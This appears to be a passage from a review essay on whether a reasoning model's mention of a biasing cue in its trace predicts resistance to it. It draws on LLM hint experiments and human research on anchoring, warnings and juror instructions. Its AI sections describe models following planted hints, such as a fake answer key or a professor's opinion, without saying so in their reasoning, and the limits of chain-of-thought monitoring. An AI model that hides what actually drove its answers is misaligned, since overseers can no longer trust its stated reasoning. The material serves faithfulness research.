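# Does a reasoning model's acknowledgment of a biasing cue predict resistance to it?

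## What counts as acknowledging a cue, and what counts as resisting it?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps form its reasoning trace, which some systems keep separate from the answer the user sees. Prompts often contain things that should not affect the answer but may, such as a stray number or somebody's wrong guess. When researchers add such things on purpose, they call them cues, and a cue that suggests an answer is a hint. Sometimes the model mentions the cue in its trace. A reader may take this as a sign that the cue did not bias the answer, but that inference needs to be tested empirically.

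In *Beyond Accuracy*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) planted cues in 500 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic questions. In one problem, Ali has $21 and Leila gives him half of her $100, so the answer is 71. One version of the prompt adds a nearby sign displaying 72. Another begins with a friend who says the answer is 69 and asks the model to check. Neither addition changes the correct answer. A model can mention the friend or not, whether it answers 71 or 69.

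### The experiment and its three outcomes

A cue experiment asks a model the same question with and without a cue and compares the answers. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered each question once without a hint and then once with each of six hints, including the opinion of a Stanford professor and a fake answer key in the question's metadata. Young counted a hint as having influenced the model only if the model changed its answer to the hinted one. This rule excludes cases where the model had already chosen the hinted answer without the hint, and cases where it switched to some other answer. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, used a looser rule that counts any choice of the hinted wrong answer, so the total includes some mistakes the model would have made without the hint.

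Comparing a model's answers with and without the cue gives three possible outcomes. *Following* means moving from the uncued answer to the one the cue points to, or towards it. *Resistance* means giving the same answer as without the cue. *Overcorrection* means moving from the uncued answer away from the cue, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Suppose a model estimates a tower's height at 300 meters without a cue. When the prompt includes the irrelevant number 100, an estimate of 220 is following, 300 is resistance and 340 is overcorrection. A resistant answer can still be wrong, as it would be here if the tower were 250 meters high.

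Multiple-choice questions leave little room for overcorrection, which can show only if the hint names the option the model would otherwise have chosen and the model abandons that option because of the hint. In Mehta's and Young's experiments, every hint names a wrong option, so overcorrection can show only on questions the model would otherwise have gotten wrong.

All three definitions depend on what the model would have done without the cue, which is hard to establish because most models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, work out what repeated runs can and cannot establish. Suppose the hinted answer turns up in 10 of 100 runs without the hint and in 40 of 100 runs with it. If at most 10 of those 40 runs would have reached that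 answer without the hint, the hint influenced at least 30 of them, or 75%. Epidemiologists call this share the excess fraction. The experiment gives a rate for the whole batch but can't identify which responses the hint influenced.

Young set the randomness to its minimum, which helps, but each side of the comparison still has only one run. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) use a finer measure in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*. They compare the probability a model gives the hinted answer with and without the hint, and label the model as influenced when the shift passes a threshold. This can detect an influence too weak to change the answer.

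### Two measures of the pull

For questions with one right answer, the simplest measure is the correct-to-wrong rate, which is the share of cued trials in which the model was right without the cue and wrong with it. Sun and colleagues found a rate of just over 1% for both of their models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind the models of late 2026. The measure counts any wrong answer, whether or not it matches the hint. If the right answer is 71 and the friend suggests 69, a final answer of 73 counts as a failure just as 69 does, even if it comes from an addition mistake that has nothing to do with the friend.

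Direction matters most in research on anchoring, the pull of a number seen beforehand on a later numerical estimate. The standard measure goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They had a calibration group estimate a set of uncertain quantities with no anchor, and then took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for other people. The anchoring index is

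(median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor).

In the tower example, with anchors of 100 and 500 meters, median estimates of 220 meters after the low anchor and 380 after the high one would give an index of 160 ÷ 400, or 0.4. An index of 0 means that the median estimates were the same after both anchors, and an index of 1 means that they were as far apart as the anchors. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) report that people usually score around 0.4 to 0.6. They measured 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model.

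If the estimates had been 320 after the low anchor and 280 after the high one, the index would be −0.1, indicating overcorrection. Huang and colleagues got negative values on a few questions, but they took the absolute value before averaging, so their totals don't show whether a model moved towards the anchor or away from it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) distinguishes the two directions. Each model picks from a numbered scale, and the bias score is the shift in the average choice between the uncued and cued versions, divided by the length of the scale. The size of the score shows how sensitive the answer is to the cue, and its sign shows whether the shift is in the direction typical of people or the opposite direction.

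Even a signed anchoring index can mislead, because it compares the two anchored estimates with each other and not with an uncued one. If the uncued estimate is 300 and the model's estimate is 340 after either anchor, the index is 0, even though the estimate has moved away from the low anchor and towards the high one. Prior knowledge also matters. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B showed exactly zero anchoring on factual quantities and almost total anchoring on invented ones. For a made-up commodity, the anchor is the only information available, so using it may be sensible. Resisting a cue is easy when the answer is already known, so a fair comparison between responses that acknowledge the cue and responses that do not must use questions of similar difficulty.

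### Four grades of acknowledgment

A model acknowledges a cue when its trace explicitly refers to it. Acknowledgment has four grades, illustrated here with invented lines for the problem about Ali.

| Grade | What the trace might contain |
|---|---|
| Mentioning the cue | "The friend says 69. Half of 100 is 50." |
| Flagging it as irrelevant or suspect | "The 72 on the sign has nothing to do with Ali's money." |
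| Rejecting it | "The friend's 69 is wrong, since 21 + 50 = 71." |
| Admitting that it influenced the answer | "I get 71, but the friend seems sure, so I'll go with 69." |

These four kinds of acknowledgment differ in what they imply about resistance, so they don't form a single scale. A bare mention of the cue is compatible with any answer. Rejecting the cue suggests that the model is about to resist it, whereas a model that admits influence is reporting that it followed the cue. If a study pools all four kinds, any relationship it finds between acknowledgment and resistance may mostly reflect how many traces of each kind it included.

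Published studies count different grades as acknowledgment. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) covers cues about what a user would like to hear. It counts only the fourth grade, where the trace contains an explicit decision to tailor the answer to that preference. Sun and colleagues count the second and third grades, as their scoring rule below shows.

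### The question as a comparison

With both observations defined, the question becomes a subtraction over all the responses to cued prompts:

P(follow given acknowledged) − P(follow given not acknowledged).

The first term is the share of responses that follow the cue among those whose trace acknowledges it, and the second is the same share among those whose trace does not. A negative difference means that responses that acknowledge the cue follow it less often. If the difference is zero, acknowledgment does not help predict whether the model followed the cue. A positive difference means that models mention the cue more often when they go on to follow it, so acknowledgment is a warning sign. The difference is the right quantity for prediction, but it does not establish cause. For example, a difficult question might make a model more likely both to mention the cue and to follow it.

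It has a blind spot, because "did not follow" covers both resistance and overcorrection. Take these invented counts for a set of estimation questions:

| | Follow | Resist | Overcorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 responses that acknowledge the cue | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| 100 responses that do not | 30 | 65 | 5 |

Responses that acknowledge the cue follow it 20 percentage points less often than those that don't, but they are also slightly less likely to give the answer they would have given without it (60% against 65%). The drop in following mostly reflects more overshooting rather than protection. A study therefore needs to record overshooting as a third outcome and calculate the same difference for it, which here is +25 points.

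### Who decides that a trace acknowledges the cue

Few researchers read thousands of traces by hand, so some search for keywords instead. Young used 38 text patterns to match phrases such as "professor believes" or "previous conversation". Keyword search is free, but it misses paraphrases and doesn't account for context. Mehta's list, for example, included "notice" and "note that", which can appear in a trace that never refers to a hint.

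The other shortcut is to give a second language model the trace and a written criterion, and have it answer yes or no. In *Lie to Me*, Young used two methods to score the same 10,276 traces, all from responses that had switched to the hinted answer. Keyword matching, followed by a vote of three judge models on the traces with no match, put acknowledgment at 82.6%. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, put it at 69.7%. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), reports 74.4% for keywords alone.

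The two methods differed by 13 points overall, but by much more when the hint was the professor's opinion. For that hint, the combined method found acknowledgment in 97.3% of traces and Sonnet in 53.9%. The combined method counted 883 of these traces as acknowledgment when Sonnet did not, and the reverse happened twice. In a typical disputed trace, the model notes that the professor favors B, works through the chemistry and arrives at B "independently". A keyword search detects the mention of the professor. Sonnet was instructed to count the hint as acknowledged only if it was a reason for the answer, and not if the model mentioned it merely to dismiss, question or check it. Both readings are defensible, but they measure different degrees of acknowledgment. The choice also affects how models rank, since Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve under the combined method and seventh under Sonnet.

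The stages of the combined method apply different criteria. For one hint, an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission, the keyword list includes phrases saying that the information should not be used. A trace that rejects the hint in those words therefore passes the keyword stage, although the judges at the next stage have instructions to fail it.

Judges match human labels better than keyword filters do, but not by enough to be conclusive. Sun and colleagues labeled 50 traces by hand. Their judge agreed with 49 of the labels and their keyword filter with 45, and all the filter's errors were false positives. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested judges on the subtler question of whether the trace explicitly states that the hint influenced the answer. A small judge model matched the human labels 80% of the time, but only 36%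 of the traces it marked as admissions were also labeled admissions by the human annotators. A GPT-4o judge did better, with 87% agreement and 80% of its positives correct. Young had no human labels for comparison.

### When the scoring rule answers the question

Some scoring rules build the outcome into the definition of acknowledgment, which is a more serious problem than random disagreement between scorers. For the friend's hint, Sun and colleagues count a trace as acknowledging only if the number 69 appears within one sentence of a word such as "incorrect", "wrong" or "mistake", so quoting the 69 without rebutting it does not count. A model that quotes the friend and adopts the friend's answer will therefore almost never be scored as acknowledging the hint, while a model that writes "69 is wrong" has usually already settled on another answer.

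A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Of 200 traces, 100 mention a hint and 100 don't, and 20 responses in each group follow the hint, so mentioning it is unrelated to following it. The same traces could also be scored under two other rules, one based on words of rebuttal and the other on admissions of relying on the hint. Words of rebuttal appear in 60 of the 80 traces that mention the hint and resist it, and in 2 of the 20 that mention it and follow it. Of those 20, 15 admit relying on the hint, and no other trace does.

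| What counts as acknowledgment | Following among acknowledged | Following among the rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0 |
| Words of rebuttal | 2 of 62 (3.2%) | 38 of 138 (27.5%) | −24.3 points |
| Admitted reliance | 15 of 15 (100%) | 25 of 185 (13.5%) | +86.5 points |

The same responses can support the conclusion that acknowledgment predicts resistance, that it predicts following the cue, or that it predicts neither, depending on what counts as acknowledgment. Counting any mention of the cue as acknowledgment doesn't decide the result in advance, provided that the scorer can recognize a mention. Other grades of acknowledgment can be recorded separately.

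Flagging a cue falls between mentioning it and resisting it. Sun and colleagues count the sign showing 72 as flagged when a word such as "irrelevant" or "ignore" appears in the same sentence as the sign. A model can call a number irrelevant and still be influenced by it, so a study that scores flagging can still find that the estimate shifted. Rejecting a hint overlaps more with resisting it, but not completely, since a model can call 69 wrong in its trace and then answer 73.

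## Do people who know about a biasing influence escape it?

Psychologists have studied this question in people by looking at two kinds of awareness. The first is forewarning, in which an experimenter tells people before they make a judgment that something may bias them. The second is people noticing for themselves that something has influenced them. Someone can believe a warning that random numbers sway estimates without noticing any effect on their own estimate. The evidence on forewarning is stronger, because experimenters can choose at random who gets a warning and so measure its effect. Since they can't control who notices an influence, they can only check whether people who report one differ from people who don't.

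### What a successful correction requires

In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke used the term mental contamination for unwanted judgments, emotions or behavior that come from unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem*, a 2002 chapter that updates their account, gives the example of Ms. Green, a law firm partner who interviews Mr. Jones, a young African-American attorney. She finds him arrogant and not brilliant enough, and argues against hiring him. She wonders whether his race affected her impression, but she has no way to check because she doesn't know how her mind produced it.

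Wilson and Brekke argued that to undo such an influence, a person must be aware of the bias, be motivated to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over the response to correct it. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restates these conditions. In the tower example, one of them is missing, and the irrelevant number 100 pulls an estimate of 300 meters down to 220.

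A person who doesn't notice the influence has no reason to change the answer and says 220. This is the most likely failure, because a biased estimate feels like any other. A person who notices the influence but doesn't care, or who thinks the number might be informative, also says 220.

A person who notices and wants to correct still has to guess how far the number moved the estimate. The error that remains is the difference between the actual effect and the guess:

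| What the person believes the number did | Corrected estimate | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 220 | −80 |
| Lowered the estimate by 30 | 250 | −50 |
| Lowered it by 80 | 300 | 0 |
| Lowered it by 120 | 340 | +40 |
| Raised it by 30 | 190 | −110 |

Only one of these beliefs leads to the answer the person would have given without the cue. Someone who mistakes the direction of the bias will end up with a worse estimate than if they had not corrected at all. Even a person with the right belief may lack the control to act on it. Ms. Green, for example, can change her vote on Mr. Jones more easily than her feelings about him.

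People can't observe the bias at work, so they rely on general beliefs about what influences them and how much. Awareness can therefore lead to almost any result, depending on those beliefs. Wilson and Brekke's review, excerpted by Econlib (2010), describes earlier experiments in which awareness eliminated the bias, others in which people corrected too little or not at all, and others in which they corrected too much.

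### Anchors that people had no reason to use

Much of the best evidence comes from anchoring experiments, because an arbitrary number clearly should have no effect. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, people said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than a number from a wheel of fortune, then estimated the percentage. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, reports that the average estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. The estimates differed by 20 points and the anchors by 55, which gives an anchoring index of about 0.36. Mussweiler and Englich found a similar index among trial judges. Judges who considered a sentencing demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand of 12 months, although they knew that the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor.

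In both experiments people had to consider the number as a possible answer. Wilson and colleagues ran five experiments with students at the University of Virginia to find out whether a number would also influence people who weren't asked to do this, and whether people could avoid the influence if they tried.

In the first study, 116 students drew a slip of paper from a bag, supposedly at random. In the anchor groups, the slip always had the number 1,930. Some students compared it with the number of countries in the United Nations and others with the number of physicians in the local phone book. Everyone then estimated the number of countries. The anchor raised estimates in both groups, but only among students who knew little about the subject. Knowledgeable students gave fairly accurate answers (the correct one was 159) with or without the anchor. This fits the point that cues are easy to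 resist when people already know the answer. Experience didn't protect the trial judges in the same way, perhaps because sentencing has no single correct answer for them to remember.

The second experiment, with 549 students, varied how closely people attended to the number. Students in the anchor groups received an ID number between 1928 and 1935 and had to check something about it, such as the color of its ink or whether it was above 1920. They and a control group without ID numbers then estimated how many physicians the phone book listed. The average estimate was 221 in the control group and 755 among students who had compared their ID number with the number of physicians. The other anchor groups fell in between, with larger effects when the check required more attention. Noting only that the number had four digits had no significant effect.

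In the third experiment, 110 students copied numbers or words for what they thought was a handwriting study, and then took a health survey. Copying five pages of numbers around 4,500 raised their estimates of how many current students would get cancer in the next 40 years, but copying one page did not. It made no reliable difference whether students worked the numbers out by counting up or down or simply copied them.

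Attention therefore strengthened the anchor's effect, at least in the second experiment. People have to pay attention to a number before they can recognize it as a source of bias, so noticing an irrelevant number could initially make them more biased.

### Incentives and warnings

The last two experiments supplied some of the conditions for correction, starting with motivation in the fourth. Wilson and colleagues offered 58 students a dinner for two for the most accurate answer, either to the question about physicians or to an unrelated one about varieties of rice. The anchor strongly raised estimates of the number of physicians in both groups, and the researchers found no sign that the prize reduced its effect. But each combination of prize and anchor had only about 15 students, so they could easily have missed a moderate reduction.

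The fifth experiment told some participants about the bias and its direction. Its 408 participants again estimated the number of physicians, and all but a control group first compared that number with an ID number. Most of the anchored groups were also warned that numbers in people's heads can influence their answers to later questions, given an example, and asked to be careful not to let this happen. One version of the warning did not mention a direction, one falsely said that large numbers lower estimates, and the rest correctly said that they raise them. The timing of the warning also varied, from before the anchor to after people had written down an estimate, which they could then revise.

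Every anchored group gave significantly higher estimates than the control group, and no anchored group differed significantly from any other. On this basis Wilson and colleagues called the warnings unsuccessful, and Mussweiler and colleagues later wrote that even a warning that includes the direction does not diminish the effect. The averages suggest a less complete failure:

| Situation | Average estimate of physicians |
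|---|---|
| No anchor | 219 |
| Anchor, before any warning | 745 |
| False warning that large numbers lower estimates | 641 |
| Correct warning, in general terms | 487 |
| Correct warning that mentions the ID number | 539 |
| The same warning, after copying the ID number | 501 |

Without a warning, the anchor added 526 physicians to the average estimate. With a correct warning, it added between 268 and 320, or 40 to 50% less. These averages are unstable because each group had only about 45 people and a few very high guesses can move an average a long way. Two other results indicate that the warnings had some effect. People who got the false warning gave higher estimates than those who got a correct one, as we would expect if both groups were trying to compensate. And people who could revise their answer after a warning lowered it significantly, although not enough to remove the anchor's effect.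 The students may have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, but Wilson and colleagues considered this unlikely because the answers were anonymous.

The warnings left out one of Wilson and Brekke's conditions, knowing the size of the bias. People knew which way to adjust but not how far, and they adjusted too little. The experiment therefore fits their account. It shows that a warning doesn't remove anchoring, though it may still reduce it.

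### Did people notice the influence?

Wilson and colleagues also asked people how much the anchor had affected their own answers and other people's. On a scale from 1 to 9, 5 meant no effect and higher ratings meant that the anchor had raised the estimate.

Most people said the anchor had not affected them, but their sincere denials were poor evidence that it hadn't. In the second experiment, 79% of the anchored participants reported no effect on themselves, yet they estimated 322 physicians on average, against 221 in the control group. In the third, 86% reported no effect. Among them, those who had copied five pages of numbers expected 3,110 cancer cases, while those who had copied one page expected 1,402. In the warning experiment, the people who reported no effect estimated 365 physicians, against 219 in the control group.

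Still, people who said that the anchor had raised their answer more did tend to give higher answers, with correlations of 0.30, 0.21 and 0.26 in the same three experiments. In the warning experiment, people who denied being influenced averaged 365, compared with around 500 in the correctly warned groups. So in people, admitting an influence went with following the anchor more, not with resisting it. The relationship is weak, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in estimates. It also may not show that people noticed the influence. Wilson and colleagues point out that people who had given a high number could have inferred afterwards that the anchor must have raised it.

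The warning experiment showed most clearly that people can be told about a bias without noticing it in themselves. Participants learned that anchoring happens and which way it pushes judgments, but they still believed it had barely affected them. The warnings changed ratings of the anchor's effect on other people, which averaged 4.92 after the false warning and about 6 among people who got a correct warning late in the procedure. Ratings of the effect on oneself did not differ between the groups.

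The prize for accuracy had a similar effect on self-assessment. Students competing for the prize on the question about physicians rated themselves as less influenced than other people (5.18 against 5.63), although the anchor affected them no less. Those competing for the prize on the other question rated themselves as more influenced than other people (5.75 against 5.33). The result is tentative because only 22 people gave these ratings, but it suggests that trying hard can make people feel less biased without reducing their bias.

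### The bias blind spot

This tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself is called the bias blind spot. Researchers measure it by describing a bias, asking people to rate how prone to it they are and how prone the average person is, and subtracting the self-rating from the rating of the average person.

If people who recognize their own biases were better at avoiding them, people with a smaller blind spot, who see less of a gap between their own biases and other people's, should be less biased. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) tested this in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* by having the same people rate how prone they and others were to various biases and complete tasks that measure those biases. People's overall blind spot was generally unrelated to how biased they were on the tasks. The same held for individual biases, including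 anchoring: people who thought themselves less prone to anchoring than others were anchored about as much as people who didn't. People who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability and on questionnaires about careful thinking had, if anything, larger blind spots, but they were generally no less biased on the tasks.

These results concern people's general views of their own susceptibility. Someone who notices an influence while judging, and thinks "that number is pulling me up", might still correct for it successfully. The ratings in Wilson and colleagues' study come closer to this case because they concern one particular answer, but participants gave them only after answering.

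### When the anchor comes from the person's own head

The anchors in the experiments so far came from outside, but people can also supply their own. For example, many people asked for the freezing point of vodka start from the freezing point of water, which they know is too high, and adjust downwards. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, argued that this adjustment takes effort, so a warning or a payment for accuracy should make people adjust further. They thought that an anchor from outside works by bringing to mind information that agrees with it, which extra effort would not undo.

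Two experiments tested the idea. In the one on forewarning, 48 people at a large train station near Boston answered six questions for which they generated their own anchors and six for which anchors were provided. A warning made people adjust more from their own anchors but had no effect with the provided ones. This difference seemed useful because, if it held, telling people about a bias would help whenever the bias came from stopping a deliberate process too soon.

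Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the experiment with the original questions in three larger samples and did not reproduce the result. The samples were 207 students online, 195 students in a laboratory and 197 local residents. As a warning, the researchers described a real estate agent who values a house by first thinking of the last one she assessed, and they asked people to adjust enough to give the most accurate estimate they could. With self-generated anchors, the warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, made no difference in another and decreased it in the third. Across all 599 people, about twelve times the original number, it had no significant effect. The warning also had no significant effect with the provided anchors.

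The three samples differed more than chance would easily explain, so a warning may help in circumstances nobody has identified. But the best evidence that a warning works for one type of anchor was a single experiment with 48 people, and the larger replications do not support it.

### Why knowing may not be enough

There are two main explanations of how an anchor moves an estimate, and they differ in what awareness could do about it.

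Mussweiler and Strack explain anchoring by selective accessibility, meaning that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. Someone asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations is above or below 65% first considers whether it could be 65%. This brings to mind supporting facts, such as that Africa is a huge continent with more countries than one can easily remember. These facts are still fresh when the person makes an estimate, so the estimate comes out high. If this is right, a person can reject the number 65 completely and remain biased, because the facts that came to mind are true and relevant and show no sign of having been prompted by the anchor.

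Mussweiler and colleagues describe a direct test in which people judged whether the average price of a German car was above or below either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, then decided as fast as possible whether strings of letters were words. After the high price, they were quicker to recognize words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", and after the low price, words such as "VW". The meaning of the question also matters. An anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate affects estimates of its height more than estimates of its width, which would be odd if only the number mattered.

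The older explanation, from Tversky and Kahneman, is insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor and, if it seems implausible, move away in steps until they reach a value that seems plausible. Because plausible values form a range, they stop at the edge nearest the anchor. In the tower example, someone who finds anything from 220 to 380 meters plausible would stop at 220 when starting from 100, and at 380 when starting from 500. Awareness could help more under this explanation, because a person who knows about the problem could keep adjusting. They would still need to know how far to go, since every value from 220 to 380 already seems plausible.

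Neither explanation is well supported. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, regard selective accessibility as falsified, citing Harris and colleagues (2019) and Bahník (2021). They tested the insufficient adjustment model's prediction that people with less time to adjust give estimates closer to the anchor, and found no such effect in four preregistered experiments with 898 people.

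In one of them, 180 people estimated the lengths of 30 rivers, each with a hint that the true length was above or below some number. Half had two minutes for the whole set and half had as long as they liked. Anchoring was very large, with estimates about 1,567 kilometers longer for high anchors than for low ones, though the rivers were equally long on average. It was not significantly larger under the time limit. Alone, this experiment would be a weak test, because only the first six rivers counted and the people with the time limit did not report feeling more hurried. Two others limited the time for each item, used different kinds of anchoring questions, and still found that the time limit had no effect on anchoring. A laboratory experiment in which people judged letters in a grid found the same, but its anchors had no effect at any speed.

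Röseler and colleagues conclude that researchers should discard the current adjustment model, though they still think some other adjustment model is the most promising approach. The experimenters supplied all the anchors, so the results apply less directly to anchors that people generate themselves. Because anchoring has no settled explanation, we can't say exactly why warnings fall short. Wilson and Brekke make a simpler point, which is that people who can't observe how much a number has changed their estimate can't reliably correct for it. This doesn't depend on either mechanism.

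### Considering the opposite

One remedy that avoids this difficulty is to have people think of reasons why the anchor, or their first conclusion, might be wrong, rather than try to subtract the bias.

*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested two instructions for reducing bias in people with strong views on the death penalty. Participants read research on whether it deters murder, and such readers usually rate a study as more convincing when it supports their side. Asking them to be as objective and unbiased as possible did not help. Asking them to consider whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction reduced the bias. Both groups had heard that bias was a concern, but only the second had a procedure for checking their reasoning.

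Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) applied the strategy to anchoring in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*. They asked car experts to value a used car after mentioning a high or a low price. Experts who first gave reasons against that price were less influenced by it. Selective accessibility predicts this result, because looking for reasons against the anchor brings to mind facts that the anchor had led them to overlook. The strategy could work even if that theory is wrong, because someone who has listed reasons why a price is too high has better grounds for a lower estimate. Unlike a warning, it doesn't require the person to know the size of the bias.

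### Jurors who must disregard what they heard

Courts routinely rely on jurors' awareness of a biasing influence to protect against it. When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, such as a confession from an illegal wiretap, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. This instruction identifies the influence precisely and comes from an authority. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* reports that appeals courts repeatedly accept it as sufficient protection for defendants.

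*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. It found that inadmissible evidence reliably shifts verdicts toward the side it supports, and that instructing jurors to ignore the evidence does not effectively eliminate this effect. As with the anchoring warnings, the instruction could still reduce the effect.

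Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, show how large the reduction can be. Their participants, 1,432 people in the United States, acted as jurors in a deliberately ambiguous theft case. Learning that the defendant had a criminal record did not make them more likely to convict, in several versions of the experiment. A wiretapped confession did, and the researchers tried four ways of getting people to disregard it. Converted from odds to percentages, their results were:

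| What the mock jurors heard | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| No confession | 56% |
| Confession, no instruction | 94% |
| Confession, and an instruction to disregard it | 82% |
| The same, with an explanation of how the wiretap violated the defendant's rights | 83% |
| The same, with a reminder that disregarding it is hard and a request to make the effort | 75% |
| The same, with a small bonus for matching the majority verdict of people who never heard it | 75% |

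All four instructions lowered the conviction rate significantly, but none brought it back to 56%. The plain instruction removed about a third of the confession's effect. The request for effort and the bonus each removed about half, but their advantage over the plain instruction could be due to chance, since each group had only roughly 90 people. Engel and colleagues describe the bonus as similar to considering the opposite, because it directs people to imagine a trial in which the confession never came up.

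Unlike a number on a slip of paper, a confession is evidence of guilt. Engel and colleagues note that some jurors care more about reaching an accurate verdict than about following the rules of evidence. Such a juror knows about the influence and chooses to keep it, which in Wilson and Brekke's terms is a failure of motivation. The bonus should have weakened that motive, since it rewarded people for reaching the verdict they would have reached without the confession. People offered the bonus still had a conviction rate 19 points higher than people who had not heard the confession. Either 50 cents was too little to change their minds about using it, or they could not work out what they would have thought without it.

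## When does awareness make people overcorrect?

The warnings and court instructions described so far mostly moved people only part of the way back towards the answer they would have given without the influence. Researchers studying trait priming reported the opposite error, overcorrection. In these experiments, people first see words for a personality trait and then judge somebody whose behavior can be interpreted in more than one way. Psychologists call a shift in judgment towards the words assimilation, which corresponds to following a cue, and a shift away from them contrast. Many came to believe that awareness of the words determined which occurred.

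*Category Accessibility and Impression Formation* (Higgins, Rholes and Jones, 1977) reported that trait words people had just held in memory could sway their impression of a stranger. Sixty Princeton undergraduates named the background colors of slides while remembering words, including four traits. In a supposedly unrelated reading test, they then read about Donald, who had shot the Colorado rapids, piloted a jet-powered boat without knowing much about boats, and rarely changed his mind. Of the ten students who had memorized "adventurous", "self-confident", "independent" and "persistent", seven described Donald mostly positively and one mostly negatively. Of the ten who had memorized "reckless", "conceited", "aloof" and "stubborn", one described him mostly positively and seven mostly negatively. Equally flattering or unflattering words that didn't fit Donald, such as "neat" and "clumsy",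 did not have this effect. When nine students were asked whether the first task had affected the second, only one had noticed that some of the words matched his description of Donald.

### People who remembered the words

Lombardi, Higgins and Bargh (1987) compared people who could later recall the priming material with people who couldn't. According to Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, those who recalled it were more likely to show contrast and those who didn't were more likely to show assimilation. Newman and Uleman (1990) found something similar. Recall is like an unprompted acknowledgment in a reasoning trace because researchers can observe who shows it but don't control it. In Lombardi and colleagues' account, people who are unaware of the priming event when they judge inevitably assimilate, while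 people who are aware of it may show either assimilation or contrast.

Strack and colleagues pointed out that contrasting somebody with a set of words could cause people to remember the words, rather than the reverse. Contrasting may require thinking about the words more, which would make them easier to recall.

### The reminder experiment

To test for a causal effect, Strack and colleagues gave some of their 83 students a reminder and others none. The students followed taped instructions through three supposedly separate tasks. In the first, they heard ten tones, each with a word before and after it. They marked whether the tone was high or low and wrote down the word before it. Four of these words were adjectives, meaning "friendly" or "helpful" for some students and "dishonorable" for others. The students then circled numbers divisible by 7.

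Next, half of them had 40 seconds to answer four questions about the tones. The questions asked whether they could tell the tones apart, how many of the words were adjectives and how many were nouns, and how well they remembered which adjectives and which nouns had gone with a high tone. This brought the words back to mind without suggesting that the words might bias anything.

Finally, everybody heard about Thomas, a student research assistant with access to faculty offices. His roommate had failed an exam and was afraid of failing it again, so Thomas agreed to get him some of the questions, which was both helpful and dishonest. The students rated how likeable Thomas was, described him in a sentence or less, and rated him on a scale from dishonest to friendly and helpful. Two judges who didn't know which group a student belonged to scored the descriptions. In the results, higher numbers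 are more favorable to Thomas:

| Measure | Reminder | Friendly words | Dishonorable words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability (1 to 9) | No | 6.10 | 4.95 | +1.15 |
| | Yes | 5.60 | 6.95 | −1.35 |
| Dishonest to friendly (1 to 9) | No | 6.15 | 4.60 | +1.55 |
| | Yes | 5.65 | 6.91 | −1.26 |
| Own description (1 to 5) | No | 2.87 | 1.85 | +1.02 |
| | Yes | 2.55 | 2.57 | −0.02 |

Without the reminder, students judged Thomas in line with the words they had written down. With the reminder, those who had written words for "dishonorable" rated him more favorably than those who had written words for "friendly". This reversal appeared on both rating scales, but in the students' own descriptions the reminder only removed the difference. In the results section, the researchers present the reversal as an implication of their hypothesis, but in the discussion they say they had not predicted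 it.

Every student saw one set of trait words or the other, so the experiment has no uncued rating to compare with. The results still indicate some overcorrection, provided that the reminder itself didn't change how people rated Thomas. If his uncued likeability was 5.60, the students reminded of friendly words resisted them and those reminded of dishonorable words overcorrected by 1.35 points. If it was 6.95, only the students reminded of friendly words overcorrected. If it was in between, both groups did.

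The reminder raised likeability by 2 points after the negative words but lowered it by only half a point after the positive ones. Strack and colleagues suggest that people expect others to be fairly decent, so they suspect that a negative influence has shifted their judgment more than a positive one would, and they correct for it more.

They also distinguish two ways of correcting. A person can set the suspect information aside and form the judgment again, if they have enough other information that the influence hasn't affected. Otherwise they can only shift their answer in the opposite direction by a guessed amount, which may be too large. Shifting the answer leaves the underlying impression unchanged, so the original influence should still show up in other judgments. If the students had only shifted their ratings, their descriptions of Thomas should still have leaned towards the words.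 The descriptions leaned neither way, but they don't settle which method the students used.

### Correcting for a bias that people believe in

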